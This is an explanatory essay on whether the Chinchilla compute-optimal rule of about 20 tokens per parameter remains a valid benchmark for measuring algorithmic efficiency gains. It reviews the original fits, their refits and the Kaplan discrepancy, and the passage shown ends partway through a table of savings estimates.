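# Is the Chinchilla compute-optimal allocation still the right benchmark for efficiency gains at the largest training scales?

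## Training budgets, scaling laws and how efficiency gains are measured

The Chinchilla rule is a guideline for dividing a fixed amount of computing power between making a large language model bigger and training it on more text. The ratio is about 20 tokens of text (words or pieces of words) for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) derived the rule from more than 400 training runs and tested it by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that gave the rule its name.

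Researchers who study the pace of AI progress also use the Chinchilla rule as a standard for what a well-split training budget can achieve. They need such a standard to estimate how much less computing power a given level of performance takes now than it did some years ago, and how much of that saving came from splitting budgets better between model size and training data. But developers have begun to repeat text, select it more carefully and train small models for far longer than the rule prescribes, so it may no longer be the right standard.

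### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the parameters, and their number, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. The Chinchilla rule covers only pretraining, so it does not apply to those gains.

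Researchers score pretraining by cross-entropy loss. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30 nats. Raising that probability to one in five would lower the loss to 1.61 nats.

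No model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable: many words could follow "she opened the". The floor that this unpredictability sets is the irreducible loss. Everything above it is reducible loss, which more parameters or more data can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the two together as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite model, and the term with D the penalty for having trained on a finite amount of text. Experiments have to supply all five constants. Nobody observes E directly, and the estimates that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, collected run from 1.68 to 2.01 nats. Part of that spread is real, since some text is more predictable than other text. For the same reason a loss on one dataset does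 not compare directly with a loss on another.

### Why training costs about 6ND

Training compute, C, is a count of FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. It then has to work out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much again, 4N. The total is 6N per token, so a full run takes

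C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives a training compute of about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which Kaplan and colleagues justify for models that are wide relative to the length of text they read at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, N must count only those active parameters.

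### Power laws and diminishing returns

Over the ranges researchers have tested, reducible loss falls roughly as a power law of compute. This means that multiplying compute by a given factor shrinks reducible loss by a fixed proportion, whatever the starting point. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

The exponents are small. Gundlach and colleagues measured one of 0.093 for their small Transformers (the Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models). Their fitted curve gives a reducible loss of 2.80 nats at 10^16 FLOP, 2.26 at 10^17 and 1.83 at 10^18. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.54 nats, and the second lowers it by 0.44 while adding ten times as much compute as the first. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

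*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, calls a power law of this kind a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. Extrapolating from small runs to the largest ones therefore assumes that the slope stays the same over that range.

### The allocation question

Training compute is roughly six times the product of model size N and token count D, so with a fixed budget a larger model trains on less text. GPT-3's budget would also have trained a model of 17.5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or one of 1.75 trillion parameters on 30 billion tokens. If the model is too small, it lacks the capacity to learn all it could from the text, and if it is too large, there is too little text to make use of most of its capacity. The compute-optimal allocation is the split between these extremes that gives the lowest loss.

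Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most added compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, they would train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and tokens equally, each by about 3.2 times for the same tenfold increase in compute, which keeps the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

The Kaplan and Chinchilla recommendations diverge as budgets grow. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponents (0.73 for parameters, 0.27 for tokens) cut the tokens-per-parameter ratio by a factor of 24, while the Chinchilla rule keeps it constant. The compute wasted by following the wrong rule therefore depends on the size of the run, which makes the efficiency gain from following the right one harder to measure.

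### The compute-equivalent gain

Improvements in AI are hard to compare when they are measured in different units. One technique may lower the loss by a tenth of a nat, while another raises a mathematics score by ten points. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes training compute as a common unit. If a model with the improvement is trained with compute C, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to perform equally well, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the unimproved model would need five times the training compute.

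Under this definition, the gain depends on the measure of performance. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from InstructGPT, an early method of training models to follow instructions, above 3,900 on instruction-following but found none on many other language tests. The definition also requires compute-optimal training both with and without the improvement, because otherwise C′ would include compute that the older method had wasted. The unit of measurement therefore assumes some allocation rule, even when it is used to measure the gain from a better one.

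Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, represents the gain on a graph of capability against compute. An innovation shifts the curve to the left, and the gain is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves. A single number describes that distance only if the curves are parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of the compute budget, f(C). If A is the older, reference algorithm and A′ is the newer one, A′ trained with compute C/f(C) matches A trained with compute C. The familiar multiplier is the value of f at one chosen budget.

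A made-up example shows what the function adds. Suppose the reference algorithm has a reducible loss of 100 × C^−0.10. Algorithm P has the same exponent and reaches any given loss with half the compute the reference needs. Algorithm Q has a steeper exponent, −0.12, and a coefficient chosen so that it is also exactly twice as efficient as the reference at 10^18 FLOP.

| Compute of the reference run | Its reducible loss | P needs | Gain of P | Q needs | Gain of Q |
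|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.58 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 2 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 2 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 0.79 | 5.0 × 10^20 | 2 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 6.3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.40 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2 | 5.0 × 10^22 | 20 |

P and Q both give a gain of 2 at 10^18 FLOP, so an experimenter who compares them only at that budget cannot tell them apart. If developers adopt Q and then enlarge their runs, the measured gain grows from 2 to 20, which a historian may mistake for a stream of new discoveries even though nobody has invented anything since Q. The gain from Q also depends on whether the budget is fixed for the reference method or for Q. Matching a reference run of 10^24 FLOP takes one-twentieth of the compute with Q, a gain of 20. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's budget instead, and by that measure the gain is about 36, because matching a 10^24 FLOP run of Q takes about 36 times as much compute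 with the reference method. For P, the gain is 2 either way.

Both patterns occur in practice. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for the older LSTM design, which reads text one token at a time, and the measured gain rose from 7.9 to 29 as they moved to a lower loss. Their modern Transformer and one without several post-2017 refinements had nearly parallel curves, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. These models were small, with at most 29 million parameters, so the patterns are better established than any figure extrapolated from them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) counts the move from the Kaplan allocation to the Chinchilla rule among the scale-dependent gains. It is an unusual case, because in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation the curves for the two allocations first approach each other and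 then separate, so no single change of exponent describes the gap.

### Recipe and yardstick

The Chinchilla rule can serve as a benchmark in two ways. Developers can use it as a recipe for choosing how many parameters and tokens to use. Analysts can use it as a yardstick to convert a loss into the compute that a well-allocated run would have needed to reach it.

Analysts differ in how much of the Chinchilla rule they use as a benchmark. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used the form of the Chinchilla loss formula but replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data that grow with each year of progress, then fitted the result to 231 published models. Their method does not directly use the ratio of 20. Gundlach and colleagues relied on the rule more heavily. To estimate the gain from changing the allocation, they assumed that the Chinchilla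 formula and its constants were correct and calculated how much a developer who followed Kaplan would have lost. Under that assumption, no split can beat the Chinchilla optimum, so if a better one exists, the calculation will count it as a waste of compute.

The Chinchilla rule can still be a useful benchmark when developers have good reason not to follow it. A developer who expects millions of users may well train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, accepting a higher training bill because the model will be cheaper to run. The Chinchilla formula, if it is accurate that far from the optimum, still gives the smallest training budget that would have reached the same loss. The difference between that budget and the actual one is the extra amount the developer spent on training to get a smaller model.

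Conversely, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter could remain good advice even if the efficiency gains computed from the Chinchilla formula were badly wrong, because measuring gains requires more precision than choosing an allocation. Kaplan and colleagues found that models somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum need little extra compute, so the allocation can be slightly off without much harm. Measuring gains, however, requires a formula that predicts loss accurately across the whole range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues invert the Chinchilla curve, required compute varies with reducible loss to the power −6.5, so a 10 per cent error in reducible loss changes the inferred compute by a factor of nearly two. A mistaken value of E, the irreducible loss, causes such errors, and they get worse as models improve because the reducible loss shrinks.

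### What counts as a data-allocation innovation

Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" for everything about training except the amount of compute, from the network design to the balance of parameters and data. This definition is convenient for adding up total progress, but crediting allocation separately requires a narrower category. A data-allocation innovation is a change in how a training budget is divided between parameters and tokens, or in which tokens are used and how often. The standard example is the move from the Kaplan allocation to the Chinchilla rule, which changes N and D but keeps the same network design and stock of text. Another is training on a limited stock of text four times instead of once.

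An architecture change alters the network itself, as when the Transformer replaced the LSTM. Its effect can be separated from the effect of how compute is allocated, at least in theory. Gundlach and colleagues kept one older Transformer design and recalculated its performance as if its developers had followed Kaplan's allocation, so any difference came from allocation alone.

The line between allocation and better data is harder to draw. Newly written textbooks or synthetic text from another model enlarge or improve the stock of data available to a developer. Allocation is the choice of how to spend the budget on the existing stock. By that test, filtering out poor documents counts as allocation, though its benefit comes from the quality of what remains and many accounts list it under data quality. The share of progress attributed to allocation therefore depends on how an analyst classifies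 filtering, even for the same training runs.

Improvements overlap, so the efficiency gain measured for one change alone can overstate what it contributes alongside others. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the changes that lead from the LSTM to a modern Transformer and got a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was a factor of 7.9.

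## The Chinchilla rule: derivation, constants and disputes over the fit

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and the loss formula that analysts invert to measure efficiency gains both come from the same batch of training runs. Later researchers re-analysed both and found almost the same ratio but different constants for the formula. With the revised constants, a given reduction in loss corresponds to a noticeably different amount of compute.

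### Three ways of finding the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used these runs to estimate the exponent a in N_opt ∝ C^a, which describes how fast the compute-optimal model size N_opt grows with compute C. The optimal number of tokens then grows as C^(1−a), so if a is 0.5, model size and token count grow at the same rate.

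For their training-curve method, they trained each of a set of fixed model sizes four times, with planned run lengths spanning a factor of 16, and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they then found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count at that point. A straight line fitted to these points on logarithmic axes gave an exponent of 0.50.

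For its fixed-budget method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, the final loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the paper fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. That size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49.

For the formula method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants in their loss formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses from both sets of runs. They measured error with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outlying runs. The optimal model size then follows by algebra, and it grows as compute to the power 0.46.

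| Method | Exponent a | 10th to 90th percentile | Tokens for a model of 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 21.2 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | 26.5 trillion |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 94.1 trillion |

Hoffmann and colleagues treated the exponents as agreeing, but the small differences between them matter after a long extrapolation. For a model of a trillion parameters, the formula method recommends more than four times as much text as the training-curve method, as the last column shows. The formula method's interval is also about fifty times narrower than one would expect from a few hundred runs, and this turned out to have the same cause as the disagreement between the methods.

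The result did not depend much on the training data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget method on other datasets, the exponent was 0.50 for C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 for code from GitHub.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, had a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. For Gopher's budget, the three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

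Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly against Gopher's 60.0, and did worse in only four subjects. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, it averaged 65.1 per cent against 54.4. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a standard language-modelling collection, but Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on that result because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test passages.

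Besides its allocation, Chinchilla differed from Gopher in its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and, slightly, in how it split text into tokens and in its mix of sources. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the new optimiser improved the loss by itself, so some of Chinchilla's lead comes from that change. The comparison also covers only two ratios, 20 tokens per parameter and about 1. It is good evidence that Gopher was far too large for its compute budget, but it does little to show that 20 is the best ratio, since nobody trained a 40-billion-parameter model with the same compute to see whether it would have done better still.

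### Deriving the optimum

The formula method is the one that matters most for measuring efficiency, because it predicts a loss for any combination of parameters and tokens, including bad ones. The derivation takes a few lines. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The parameter penalty A/N^α falls with N and the data penalty B/D^β rises, and the lowest loss lies where the slope is zero:

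−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Making the model 1 per cent larger cuts the parameter penalty by about α per cent. With compute fixed, the model must then train on 1 per cent less text, which raises the data penalty by about β per cent. At the optimum the two changes in loss cancel, so the penalties are equal if α and β are equal.

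Solving for the two quantities gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

and dividing one by the other gives the best number of tokens per parameter:

D_opt/N_opt = G^(−2)·(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

The irreducible loss E has dropped out, so an error in E does not affect the recommended allocation. When α equals β, the exponent on compute is zero and the ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that, with both exponents near 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A, and the formula gives no deeper reason for that ratio.

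If α is larger than β, the parameter penalty shrinks faster than the data penalty as runs grow. Data then becomes the main constraint, and the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute, whereas it falls if β is larger. The Chinchilla rule of equal growth therefore depends on the two fitted exponents being about equal, and a small error in either one changes the recommended ratio for large runs.

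The same algebra gives the curve that analysts invert. Along the optimum, the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β).

### The refitted constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula method without access to the original data. They recovered the data from a published chart that shows each training run as a dot, positioned by model size and compute and coloured by loss. The chart was a vector graphic, so the file contained exact positions and colours, but the colour scale limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01 nats. They extracted 245 runs, dropped five outliers with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

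Their constants differed from the published ones by far more than chance would explain, for two reasons. The simpler reason is that Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β to 0.28 in print, while a comment in their paper's source file gives 0.2849. For a run of 100 billion tokens, that rounding raises the data penalty by about 13 per cent.

The unrounded constants still fitted the data significantly worse than the new ones. The original team confirmed that the remaining fault was in the fitting program. It averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the value so small that the program stopped before reaching the best constants. The same fault explains the narrow interval. To estimate uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to many random subsets of their runs, but each refit stopped almost where it had started, so the results were all similar. Besiroglu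 and colleagues calculate that a correctly estimated interval of that width would have required about 600,000 training runs.

| | Original, unrounded | Refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (nats) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Best tokens per parameter at 10^21 FLOP | 34 | 22 | |
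| … at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP (Gopher's budget) | 59 | 18 | |
| … at 10^26 FLOP | 93 | 16 | |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | ×88 | ×49 | |

The last four rows come from putting the constants into the equations above. With the original constants, the best ratio rises by 22 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute and passes 70, the figure Besiroglu and colleagues quote for those constants, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With the refitted constants, it falls by about 6 per cent per tenfold increase and stays near 20 throughout. The refit removed the disagreement between the three methods, and Chinchilla's actual ratio of 20 now agrees with all of them. The rounded constants as printed give 93 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget, which is a good reason to avoid them.

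The refit does not settle whether the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters rises or falls with scale. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.018 for the exponent a. Since the ratio varies as C^(1−2a), its exponent is −0.025 with a standard error of 0.036, which is compatible with a slow rise, a slow fall or no change. For runs of 10^26 FLOP and above, they find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit.

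The changes in E and γ matter more than the ratio for measuring efficiency gains. At Chinchilla's size and token count, the original constants predict a loss of 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 is reducible. The refitted constants predict 1.97 nats, with 0.16 reducible. The 0.05-nat difference between these predictions is at least as large as the whole improvement over Gopher that either set of constants predicts (0.05 nats with the original constants, 0.03 with the refitted ones). The refit also changes how much compute an improvement is worth. Gundlach and colleagues convert reducible loss into compute using a power of −6.5, which comes from the original constants, while the refitted constants give −5.6. Besiroglu and colleagues list several other studies that relied on the original constants, including some by Epoch AI, where they worked, and suggest that many of the results may need revising.

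A later challenge to the replication's data seems to have come from reading a rounded label as an exact value. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 blog post, repeated the extraction from the original PDF and got model sizes that differed by about 10 per cent. The post traced the difference to the vertical axis, which has no tick marks. Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred the scale from the positions of the text labels, whose spacing did not match a dashed line labelled 40 billion parameters. After an exchange with two of the replicators, the blogger checked a neighbouring chart and concluded that the line is at 39.554 billion, exactly where the replication's axis positions place it.

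The blogger's alternative constants are still useful as a sensitivity test. β stays at 0.37, while E moves from 1.82 to 1.80 and α from 0.35 to 0.33, both within one standard error. The fit barely constrains A, which rises from 514 to 549 in the post's main refit but falls from 482 to 370 in its resampled estimates.

### Where Kaplan's exponent came from

Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.73 two years earlier, a result that refitting one team's data cannot explain. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Developers usually lower the rate gradually towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through, the rate had not yet fallen far enough, and short training looked worse than it was.

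Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounts for very little. They set out to reproduce Kaplan's result, starting from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting it to 0.73, and then removed its peculiarities one at a time. They used over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb.

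| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

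Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute used by the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The omission makes little difference for a large model, but it excludes roughly 90 per cent of the compute for the smallest models of Porian and colleagues. Small runs therefore appeared to use much less compute than they did.

Warmup is the opening stretch of a run, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, which was longer than the ideal training run for many small models. These models had to train on extra text to get through the warmup, which inflated the best token count at small budgets. Runs with larger budgets didn't need the extra text, so as budgets grew, the best token count seemed to rise slowly and the best model size quickly.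 When Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's parameter count, the exponent dropped by another 0.1.

The last correction concerns batch size, the amount of text a model processes between weight updates. Kaplan's batches of half a million tokens gave the smallest models only a few hundred updates per run. Once Porian and colleagues tuned batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, the exponent matched 0.5, even though they kept the learning rate constant after warmup. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, their fit predicts Chinchilla's model size to within 15 per cent.

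Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, from both model size and compute. Pearce and Song estimate that embeddings make up half the parameters of a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, and a negligible share of a very large one. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was true, used it to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, and analysed the results using Kaplan's counting method. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. In these runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

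Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, while Porian and colleagues found that better counting still left an exponent of 0.7. The accounts differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted figure of 0.73, which already included an attempt to correct for large batches. Porian and colleagues get 0.72 when they tune the optimiser but leave the counting and warmup errors in place, which suggests that warmup explains part of the gap and that Pearce and Song overlooked it. Porian and colleagues also used far more compute in their experiments. Neither team found that the learning-rate schedule had much effect.

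All of these faults are worst in small models and fade as models grow. That makes the case against Kaplan's exponent strong, because artefacts of small runs should not determine the size of large ones. It does less to confirm Chinchilla's exponent at large scale because, as Porian and colleagues acknowledge, their runs were substantially smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. They do add a second, independent set of experiments with a more modern design. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models from 2024, had found a much higher optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and attributed it to improvements in model design since Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still found a ratio of about 15, so that explanation looks doubtful.

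### How much miscounting the rule can stand

Leaving out some parameters badly misled Kaplan and colleagues, so a counting error in the Chinchilla data might matter too. Schaeffer and colleagues found a possible one. Hoffmann and colleagues list the parameter counts and network dimensions of 50 models, and the counts can be calculated from the dimensions. The standard formula gives a different count from the listed one for every model, by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four, reproduces 44 of the 50 listed counts. Attention is the part of the network that relates tokens to one another.

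Schaeffer and colleagues used the replication's code to refit the loss formula with each of the three versions of the model sizes. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. For each tenfold increase in compute, it fell by 1.2 with the listed sizes and by 0.6 with sizes from the standard formula.

They then distorted the sizes on purpose, in four ways, to see what it would take to break the result.

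Multiplying every model size by a constant, from a thousandth to a thousand, changed the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters in inverse proportion, and the ratio's trend with compute stayed flat. This is mostly a change of units. If every parameter count is twice the true one, half as many tokens per counted parameter is the same number of tokens per real parameter.

Adding a constant to every model's parameter count, or subtracting one, resembles Kaplan's omission of embedding parameters, because both change the counts of small models proportionally the most. The constants ranged from 4 million to 40 million parameters in either direction, and the smallest model had 42 million. The fitted α ranged from 0.20 with the largest subtraction to 0.48 with the largest addition, while β hardly changed. With β at 0.366, each tenfold increase in compute would halve the best ratio of tokens to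 parameters at the lowest α and raise it by 37 per cent at the highest. The largest subtraction gives an exponent a of 0.65, most of the way from about 0.5 to Kaplan's 0.73.

An error that grows or shrinks steadily with model size stretches or compresses the range of sizes. If s is the factor by which the range stretches on a logarithmic scale, the fitted α becomes α/s. Schaeffer and colleagues tested values of s from about 0.3 to 3.2. With each tenfold increase in compute, the best ratio of tokens to parameters roughly triples at the lowest value of s and drops by about 70 per cent at the highest.

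Adding random noise to the model sizes widened the uncertainty by about a factor of ten and raised the ratio, but did not give it a clear trend.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on the rule. Their refits support this for the discrepancies found in the data. The more extreme distortions change the rule completely, but they are much larger than any error found so far. The study shows that the answer does not depend on how one counts parameters. Because it reuses the losses from the original runs, it offers no new evidence on whether the formula holds for models larger than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

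### The cost of missing the best ratio

The refitted formula also gives the penalty for a wrong allocation. If a developer keeps the compute budget fixed but misses the best tokens-per-parameter ratio by a factor of k, the model is too small and the token count too large by a factor of √k each, or the other way round.

At the compute-optimal allocation, the parameter penalty makes up 51 per cent of the reducible loss and the data penalty 49 per cent. A run with the same compute but ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter uses a model √10 times smaller and √10 times as many tokens. The smaller model multiplies the parameter penalty by 10^(α/2), or 1.49, and the extra tokens multiply the data penalty by 10^(−β/2), or 0.66. The sum is 0.513 × 1.49 + 0.487 × 0.66 = 1.085, so the reducible loss is 8.5 per cent above the optimum. Since the lowest attainable reducible loss falls with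 compute as C^(−0.178), such a run needs 1.085^5.61, or 1.58, times the compute of an optimal run to reach the same loss.

| Ratio wrong by a factor of | Increase in reducible loss | Increase in loss at Gopher's budget | Extra compute, too many tokens | Extra compute, too few tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.001 nats | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 0.007 nats | 25% | 26% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 0.013 nats | 58% | 59% |

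The percentages are the same at every budget because the shares of the two penalties at the optimum do not depend on compute. To a good approximation, the required compute rises by a factor of exp[(α+β)(ln k)²/8]. Because the logarithm is squared, a small miss requires almost no extra compute, and the extra compute builds up only as the miss reaches several-fold. At Gopher's budget, the optimum is about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. A developer with that budget could train a model with 51 to 102 billion parameters and lose no more than about 4 per cent of the compute.

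The original constants give slightly smaller penalties, of about 4, 22 and 50 per cent, so this result holds whichever fit is right. However, both fits use the same formula, which is less reliable far from the optimum. It fitted badly the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded, which had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with similar budgets. All five were trained on far too few tokens, so the table may understate the penalty for extreme errors in that direction.

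The disputes have lasted partly because the loss changes little near the best ratio, which makes that ratio hard to measure. In the fixed-budget experiments, missing it by a factor of two would have changed the loss by 0.003 to 0.009 nats, which is less than the precision of the losses in the replication.

Even so, the choice between the two sets of constants matters for large runs. If the refitted constants are right, a developer who followed the original ones at Gopher's budget would have trained with 59 tokens per parameter when 18 was best, and would have needed about 13 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. At 10^26 FLOP, the two recommended ratios differ by a factor of nearly six, and the extra compute is about 30 per cent.

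## How much training compute the Chinchilla rule saved

Ho and colleagues estimated that replacing the Kaplan allocation with the Chinchilla rule reduced training compute by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.7. The upper end of the first range is close to the second estimate, but the two figures refer to training budgets about 190 times apart, so they don't confirm each other. At the same large budget, the two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of more than six.

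### What the two estimates measure

Ho and colleagues calculated the saving in an appendix, separately from their statistical fit to published models, which they say cannot isolate the effect of a specific innovation. They took one loss formula for Kaplan and one for Chinchilla, and found the lowest loss under each at a range of compute budgets. They then calculated how much compute a Chinchilla-style run would need to match the Kaplan loss. The saving rose from a factor of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale to a factor of 4 for PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. They stopped at PaLM because Google had probably trained it before the Chinchilla results came out, whereas OpenAI is unlikely to have trained GPT-4 without better scaling laws.

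The 3.7-fold saving reported by Gundlach and colleagues applies at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. That figure reflects the trend for notable models in general and is far below the compute used in the largest runs. GPT-3 had used 24 times as much three years earlier. The paper also gives a formula for the saving at any budget, which we can use to check the 3.7 and see what it depends on.

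### The formula step by step

Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla loss formula is true, with the constants as Hoffmann and colleagues printed them (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69). They then imagine a developer who has a budget C and splits it as Kaplan recommended:

N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, this developer trains a model of 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives that model a parameter penalty of 0.093 nats and a data penalty of 0.433, so its reducible loss is 0.526. The data penalty is more than four times the parameter penalty because the model is much too large for 43 billion tokens.

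The next step is to ask how much compute a well-split run would need to reach the same loss. Inverting the optimal curve gives

compute needed = 5.4 × 10^19 / (reducible loss)^6.5

which comes to 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing the developer's budget by this amount gives 3.7. The irreducible loss E cancels, because the same E applies to both runs, so the dispute over its value does not matter here.

Near 6 × 10^18 FLOP, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules recommend the same model, so the saving factor is 1, its minimum. Kaplan's models are too small below that budget and increasingly too large above it. Gundlach and colleagues write that the saving stays below a factor of ten across much of the range in current use. By their formula, though, it passes ten at about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than GPT-3's training budget.

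They also offer a simpler formula, 6.13 × 10^(−12) · C^0.508, for budgets of roughly 10^23 FLOP and up. It leaves out the parameter penalty and is too rough to use at the bottom of that range. At 10^23 FLOP it gives 3.0 where the full formula gives 7.3, and at 10^25 FLOP it gives 31 instead of 46.

### The same calculation with other constants

The printed constants are the least accurate of the three available sets. Besiroglu and colleagues published the other two, the unrounded originals and their own refitted values. The same calculation with each set gives the following savings.

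| Training compute (FLOP) | Printed constants | Unrounded originals | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
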